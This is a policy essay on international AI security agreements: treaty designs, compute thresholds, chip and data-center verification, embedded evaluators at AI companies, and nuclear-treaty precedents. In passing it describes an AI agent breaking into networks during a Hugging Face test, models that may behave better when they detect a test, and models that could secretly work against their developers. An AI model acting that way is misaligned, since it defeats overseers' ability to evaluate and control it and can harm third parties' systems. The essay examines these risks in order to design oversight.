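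China already has considerable influence in the UN's technical work. In March 2025 the ITU adopted a standard for comparing foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers use to build other AI products. According to Stokel-Walker, a Chinese state-backed academy is leading the effort to turn the standard into a testing system for wide use. If many governments adopt that system, its designers will influence what counts as a safe model, even without a treaty.

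Countries without large AI companies mostly want a share in these decisions and in the technology. At the Geneva summit, Baerbock was asked how the UN could give poorer countries real power instead of "a performative seat at the table". Balakrishnan said that any lasting arrangement must give every state a meaningful role, whatever its models, money or weapons. The call for control reflects the same concern by requesting access to expertise and trusted evaluation.

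A government that cannot test an AI model must rely on the company that built it, or on another government, to say whether it is safe. Funding shared testing centers would probably help such countries more than another seat at a summit, and it would give them a reason to support rules that mainly restrain companies elsewhere. But developers would have to give outsiders access to models that the US government treats as a strategic advantage.

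### Military AI

Governments have discussed limits on military AI for much longer, with discouraging results. In February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries at a summit in A Coruña, Spain, endorsed principles on the responsible use of military AI, but the United States and China did not. Support had fallen while the technology advanced. About 60 countries, including the United States, had endorsed a similar document in Seoul in 2024.

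Talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision, began more than a decade ago. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. In November seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed at least starting negotiations. The convention's members agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to an Associated Press report carried by WFTV.

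The convention decides by consensus, so one country can block what most of the others want. Campaigners mainly blamed Russia and said the United States had also resisted stronger language. The talks ended the day after Bessent announced that Trump and Xi wanted people involved in military decisions. The United States can hold both positions because an informal principle about "major" operations leaves a government free to build weapons that a treaty might ban. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington research group, told VOA that without clearly defined limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

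| | US–China incident channel | Call for control | Autonomous weapons talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem known | May 2024: first official talks on AI | July 2026: Hugging Face break-in | 2013: governments agree to hold talks |
| Text agreed | September 2026, in outline | September 2026 | Not yet: possible accord by 2028 |
| In force | Not applicable: not a treaty | Not applicable: voluntary | Not yet |
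| Carried out | No published operating rules | Too early | Not yet |
| Effect measured | Too early | Too early | Not yet |

Talks on military AI are an imperfect guide to talks on AI security. Agreeing to report incidents such as an escaped AI agent should be easier than agreeing to ban autonomous weapons, because governments would lose mainly some secrecy and pride instead of weapons their generals want. Limits on offensive hacking by AI would be at least as hard to agree on as limits on weapons, since the same powerful states would have to restrict themselves and could hide violations more easily.

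The weapons talks also show how waiting for every country to agree can delay a treaty. Campaigners against land mines faced the same consensus rule in the same convention during the 1990s. They went outside the convention, and willing governments finished a separate treaty within about a year. Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons could try that too, but few of the countries most likely to join are building the most advanced systems.

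## How a binding agreement could work and how long it could take

Singapore's proposal for a framework convention did not include a draft, but researchers have written detailed designs for AI treaties. The designs differ most in what triggers obligations. The trigger can be the computing power used to train a model, the capabilities the model shows in tests, or an incident involving the model.

Most designs for a binding agreement start with the computing power used to train a model, because officials can estimate it before training begins, whereas developers often learn what a model can do only when it is finished. These designs measure computing power by the number of arithmetic operations used in training, as do the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53.

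### Three treaty designs

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews earlier proposals and proposes a "conditional" treaty. Government AI safety institutes would test any model whose training exceeds a set amount of computing power, examining its inner workings at intervals during development. If an institute found an unacceptable risk, the government would have to make the developer pause. Accredited private firms would audit each developer's security and risk management. The treaty would ideally cover military models too.

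The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe, wants a much stricter treaty. Its draft, published in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would ban training that uses more than 10^24 operations. About 30 models had used more than ten times that amount by 2025, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026). Training that uses between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. The treaty would also restrict research into more efficient training, because better methods let a developer do more with the same chips.

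In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposed combining two institutions borrowed from nuclear governance. An international agency would check whether each country regulated its own developers properly. Under a separate agreement, only countries that passed could import the most advanced AI chips.

| | Conditional treaty | MIRI's treaty | Belfield's agency and chip agreement |
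|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Training above a limit that the institutes set | Training above 10^22 operations; ban above 10^24 | Training above a limit, initially 10^26 |
| Inspectors | Public institutes for models, private auditors for security | American and Chinese inspectors, with a joint technical body | National regulators, monitored by the agency |
| After a breach | Governments enforce the rules, including pauses | More monitoring, loss of chips, sanctions and, as a last resort, force | No access to advanced chips |
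| Updating | Institutes revise the limit | Technical body, subject to an American or Chinese veto | The limit rises as the largest models grow |

Withholding chips is probably the easiest of these penalties to apply, because so few companies make them. But the United States already withholds many advanced chips from China for other reasons, so the threat would have little effect there unless compliance restored access. The conditional treaty sets no penalty for a government that lets a developer carry on. MIRI's draft gives an accused government five days to answer an inquiry and, in an emergency, permits cyber or military attacks on facilities developing superintelligence. A government would need very good evidence before attacking, and evidence about hidden computing is often poor.

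For AI security, all three designs focus too heavily on training. MIRI's treaty would leave existing models in use, and some of those can already take over a hardened test network. The Hugging Face break-in happened during a test, so a limit on training would not by itself have prevented it. The conditional treaty covers more of the problem because it requires security audits as well as tests.

Tests also have limits as a trigger. Britain's AI Security Institute has said that tests cannot certify a system as safe. The researcher Luca Righetti, whose argument Scholefield and colleagues discuss, points out that passing a test of a dangerous ability does not prove a model dangerous. For example, a model that can answer questions about biology may not help somebody make a weapon. Hacking tests are closer to the real harm, because a model that takes over a realistic network has done much of what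 an attacker would do. Hacking ability is therefore a more promising trigger than most other tested abilities, provided that governments can agree on which network to use and how well to defend it.

### What inspectors could check

New chips are the easiest thing to track. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors, three make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and one makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Belfield counted one to three manufacturers for many steps in making AI chips, compared with between 6 and 59 for each nuclear item under international export controls. Inspectors at a few factories could record each chip and follow it to a declared site.

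Existing chips are harder to account for. Of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the company that owned them, but it identified the buildings that held them for only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think officials could trace much of the remainder, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for, enough to fill ten very large data centers.

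Satellites can find large data centers by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s, a common Nvidia chip, uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on such a small building. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of cooler as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-meter container. One automatic classifier of satellite images found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below that size.

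How much this matters depends on where a treaty sets its limit. If each H100 completes 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, around 40% of its maximum, the time needed to reach a limit is

time = limit ÷ (number of chips × 4 × 10^14)

| Chips at one site | Time to reach 10^24 | Time to reach 10^26 | Visible to satellites? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5 months | 79 years | No |
| 1,000 | 1 month | 8 years | Probably not |
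| 10,000 | 3 days | 9.5 months | Mostly |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 1 month | Yes, and difficult to hide |

Satellite inspection suits a limit of 10^26 FLOP fairly well, because anyone small enough to escape notice would need years to reach it. It doesn't suit MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP, which a developer with 1,000 chips in an ordinary building could pass in a month. MIRI therefore proposes moving every cluster larger than 16 H100s into a monitored site, since 16 chips would need about five years to reach the limit. That plan works only if inspectors find nearly all the existing clusters at the start.

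Enforcement gets harder with time. As training methods improve, developers need fewer operations to reach the same ability, so a treaty has to lower its limit to keep covering that ability. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as limits fall, finding hidden sites is the first part of enforcement to fail. Their 10,000-chip figure relies on a single open study, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better. But their estimate also assumes that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips if the sites were deliberately concealed.

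Inspectors can check more at a declared site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes joint monitoring of the entrances, which American and Soviet negotiators adopted for missile factories, and rates it feasible within two years. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests comparing a building with its plans, as nuclear inspectors do, to check for hidden rooms full of chips. Inspectors could also rerun part of a declared training job to see whether they get the same result.

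Security practices can be partly checked. An inspector can see whether two people must approve access to a model's weights and whether the network has an outside connection, and can hire hackers to try to get in. Inspectors can also check test results if they can rerun the test on the same model with the same tools. It is harder to ensure that the developer has supplied its strongest version and that the model isn't behaving better because it can detect the test.

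### Copies, small users and secret programs

Inspectors cannot rule out that someone has copied a model's weights. A two-terabyte model fits on one portable drive, and about 25 H100s have enough memory to hold it, or fewer if it is compressed. A thief could therefore run a stolen model on far fewer chips than satellites can detect, and so could anyone who had legally downloaded an open one. A treaty can require strong security to prevent theft, but it can do very little after a model has been stolen.

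Secret state programs are harder still, because the government that should cooperate with inspectors is the one hiding the evidence. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, and secretly ran a large weapons program for years. The later Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" of another at short notice, but no member did so in its first 25 years. Uppsala University (2026) attributes this reluctance partly to politics, since few states will accuse a country with a powerful protector, and proposes that unusual patterns in electricity use, chip exports or cloud computing should trigger an inspection automatically.

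This would spare governments from making an accusation, but false alarms could be common. A building that uses a lot of power might house a cryptocurrency mine, and a government might refuse entry to a military site for reasons unrelated to AI. Under a treaty, someone would still have to decide what to do after a refusal.

### Evaluators inside the companies

AI companies have begun to let in something like inspectors. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff members of the evaluator METR office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* lists customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models as off limits. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing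 the redacted material. Evaluators in Anthropic's lowest tier need approval to publish anything.

OpenAI's agreements, announced on 16 November, are narrower. They give METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire a separate task each. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. That is highly relevant to agents that break into other networks. None of the four tasks covers how hard it would be to steal OpenAI's weights.

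*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger Zvi, quotes terms that give Apollo six people and four months to assess OpenAI. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that when an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. The assessors cannot read the company's internal Slack messages, according to Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale.

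OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. These are fair points about a first attempt, but the rule on contacts is a serious weakness because a worried employee is less likely to talk if the employer has to know about the conversation. Five of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include protections for whistleblowers.

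Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* notes that the company admits the comparison is imperfect. A bank examiner works for the government and has legal powers to back up its questions, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI chose their own evaluators and negotiated the terms. Two people told Reuters that both companies still wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October (The Indian Express, *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*). Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and its terms for METR ten days later were much looser.

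METR's right to publish is in one way stronger than an international nuclear inspector's, since the inspector's detailed findings usually stay confidential. But the inspector's agency can report a violator to the UN Security Council, whereas METR can only tell the public. These pilots may be most useful for the practical experience they provide, because a treaty inspectorate would have to settle the same arguments over redactions, staff interviews and trade secrets, with less trust on both sides.

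### What nuclear inspectors count

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) mainly checks that nuclear material stays where governments say it is. Under the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), countries without nuclear weapons declare their material and facilities. Inspectors weigh and measure the material, put seals on containers, install cameras and take dust samples. They compare the results with the country's accounts. The agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium as enough for one bomb, so it needs to be able to detect a discrepancy of that size.

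This kind of accounting works because plutonium taken from a storeroom is no longer there. A thief can copy a model's weights and leave the original in place. There is also no equivalent of the eight-kilogram threshold for plutonium, since a smaller model next year may be as dangerous as a larger one now. Chips are more like nuclear material, but they have many more uses. The same chips can train a medical model or a hacking model, while very few civilian activities need highly enriched uranium.

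Even with these advantages, the IAEA missed a major nuclear weapons program in Iraq. Iraq was an NPT member and accepted inspections in the 1980s while it worked secretly on a bomb, partly at a complex that inspectors visited. The program came to light after the 1991 Gulf War. Six years later, the agency approved a model agreement that gave inspectors wider access, but countries could choose whether to accept it. This suggests that inspecting declared AI sites will be easier than finding undeclared ones.

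Whether a binding agreement succeeds may depend more on politics than on physics. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history. Several discuss the Baruch Plan of 1946, under which the United States offered to put atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance and rejected it. According to one account in the review, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty succeeded two decades later because each superpower could by then destroy the other and both wanted to keep the weapons from spreading.

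Washington and Beijing do not yet seem to share that sense of vulnerability about AI. Trump believes the United States has a comfortable lead, which gives him a reason to refuse limits and gives Xi a reason to distrust any treaty that would keep the two countries in their current positions. Both countries are probably more exposed to accidents and criminals than to a deliberate attack by the other, so an agreement on accidents and crime would have a better chance.

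### How long other treaties took

The IAEA also hosts a much simpler treaty, which requires countries to warn one another about nuclear accidents. The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the outside world learned of it two days later, after a Swedish power station detected radiation. Experts began drafting the treaty in July. Governments adopted it in September, five months after the explosion, and it entered into force in October.

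| Treaty | First serious talks | Opened for signature | Entry into force | From talks to force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPT | August 1965: first American draft | July 1968 | March 1970 | 4.5 years |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1980: working group in Geneva | January 1993 | April 1997 | About 17 years |
| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer | January 1982 | March 1985 | September 1988 | 6 years 8 months |
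| Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances | December 1986 | September 1987 | January 1989 | About 2 years |
| Convention on early notification of nuclear accidents | July 1986 | September 1986 | October 1986 | About 3 months |

The starting dates are a matter of judgment. The NPT took nearly 12 years if counted from 1958, when Ireland proposed a ban on spreading nuclear weapons.

The two quickest agreements, the notification convention and the Montreal Protocol, had several advantages. Radiation from Chernobyl had crossed borders, and British scientists had reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, so most governments already accepted that there was a problem. Negotiators could also build on earlier texts. The IAEA had published voluntary guidelines on reporting radioactive releases the year before Chernobyl, and the Montreal Protocol added detailed duties to the Vienna Convention.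 An existing organization ran each set of talks. The notification convention also required very little of countries, mainly a prompt warning and some facts, and only three had to join for it to enter into force.

The chemical weapons treaty required far more. Members had to destroy their stockpiles and let international inspectors into private chemical plants, and the treaty needed 65 ratifications to take effect. It was the slowest in the table and is the closest match to an AI treaty with inspections of company sites.

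Five well-known successes are not enough to forecast that a warning treaty would take months and an inspection treaty 17 years. People remember these treaties partly because they came into force. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 and is still not in force, because it requires ratification by 44 named countries. Talks on adding inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention collapsed in 2001 after more than six years. The UN's cybercrime convention still lacks most of the ratifications it needs.

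The cases suggest starting with a convention on reporting AI incidents, which could borrow most of its structure from the convention on nuclear accidents. Unauthorized access to a system in another country would trigger the duty to report, whatever the size of the model. The government of the developer or operator would have to pass on a warning and the technical details the victim needs. Compliance would be easier to verify than with a limit on training, because the victim has its own evidence of the break-in and could complain if no warning came.

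About five months have passed since the Hugging Face break-in, and no government has published a draft agreement. Governments took about as long to agree on the nuclear convention after Chernobyl. The break-in did much less harm than Chernobyl, however, and no AI organization has the IAEA's standing with both the United States and China. Most countries also do not require incidents to be reported to their own governments.

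### Ways to save time

Governments can agree to apply a treaty provisionally before it enters into force. The nuclear accident convention expressly allows this. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade governed world trade provisionally from 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995. Provisional application suits duties that officials can carry out themselves, such as answering an AI incident channel. It is less useful for inspecting companies, because many governments would first need to pass a law that lets inspectors in.

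A small founding group also saves time, as the three-country rule of 1986 shows. But under such a rule, three countries without frontier developers could bring an AI treaty into force and change almost nothing. The Montreal Protocol handled a similar problem by requiring 11 ratifications from countries that together accounted for two-thirds of global consumption of the chemicals it controlled. An AI treaty could similarly require ratification by countries that together hold a set share of the world's AI chips, though this would probably give the United States a veto.

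Technical details can go into annexes that are easier to amend than the treaty. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, does this with many of its rules, and points out that the NPT left the details of inspections to separate agreements between each country and the IAEA. Under the chemical weapons treaty, a technical change takes effect if the treaty's executive council recommends it and no member objects within 90 days. Members can vote on a disputed change.

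Even annexes can be slow to change. After attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury in March 2018, members of the chemical weapons treaty took until November 2019 to add that family of chemicals to its lists, and the change took effect in June 2020. Some researchers want to revise computing limits every couple of months. MIRI's draft would let the head of its technical body change a limit at once for up to 30 days, after which the United States and China would have to approve the change. This would probably be fast enough, but it would give one official a lot of power over a large industry.

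Mutual recognition of test results would spare developers from repeating tests in every country. Scholefield and colleagues think it may be unavoidable, because the most thorough tests need access to secret information that a developer's own government is unlikely to give foreigners. Countries have long accepted one another's certificates for aircraft that meet common standards. This depends on trust, and countries can still refuse an aircraft they think is unsafe. In March 2019, after two crashes, China and then the EU grounded Boeing's 737 MAX while the American regulator still considered it safe. An AI treaty would need a similar right to refuse. It would also depend on trust, and China is not yet in the network where testers compare methods.

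A framework convention can bring governments in early by leaving the hardest duties to later protocols, but those protocols may come slowly or never. The Montreal Protocol came 30 months after the Vienna Convention. The climate convention of 1992 led to the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, which did not enter into force until 2005. Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos, whose work Scholefield and colleagues review, suggest listing the planned protocols in the convention with a timetable for negotiating each one.

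An easy exit might also persuade reluctant governments to sign. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends letting a member leave on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances, because the fastest-built frontier data center took about that long. A member could then leave in time to respond to an outsider that was catching up. MIRI would require 12 months' notice, during which the other members could try to ensure that the departing state could no longer build superintelligence. Four months seems more likely to attract signatures, but it gives the remaining members little time to react. The length of notice would matter much less for a treaty that only requires warnings.

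### Legitimacy, secrecy and small developers

MIRI's treaty would initially give the United States and China complete control of its council, and other countries would join in a subordinate role. This reflects where the leading developers are, and a council of two can act quickly if they agree. But roughly 190 other countries would have to accept rules they did not write. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), whose contributors come largely from Chinese companies and institutes, argues for a system centered on the UN to give countries fairer representation. It also says export controls on technology are reducing the room for cooperation. Belfield's plan to make chips conditional on good regulation would face the same complaint unless countries outside the founding group could help set the conditions and appeal against a refusal.

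Inspections could expose secrets that companies and governments want to protect. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of the treaty they propose. An inspector who can read training code could take ideas to a competitor, and one who knows how a developer guards its weights would be a valuable recruit for a spy agency. Anthropic withholds model designs even from METR, partly because evaluators may also work for other companies. Inspectors could reduce the risk by working on the developer's premises, leaving with only agreed results and accepting limits on later employment. This is easier when the question is narrow, because checking that a test network has no outside connection reveals far less than checking how a model learned to hack.

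The burden on small developers depends almost entirely on the compute limit. Training with 10^22 operations takes about 7,000 hours on one H100, which costs roughly $14,000 to rent at $2 an hour. Under MIRI's treaty, a university group planning a slightly larger job would need American and Chinese inspectors to approve it. Training with 10^26 operations would cost about $140 million at the same rate, and a developer that can pay that much can also pay for an audit. A high limit would miss some dangerous models, especially as training becomes more efficient. A duty to report break-ins would cover those models without requiring a small developer to do anything until one of its agents broke into someone else's system.
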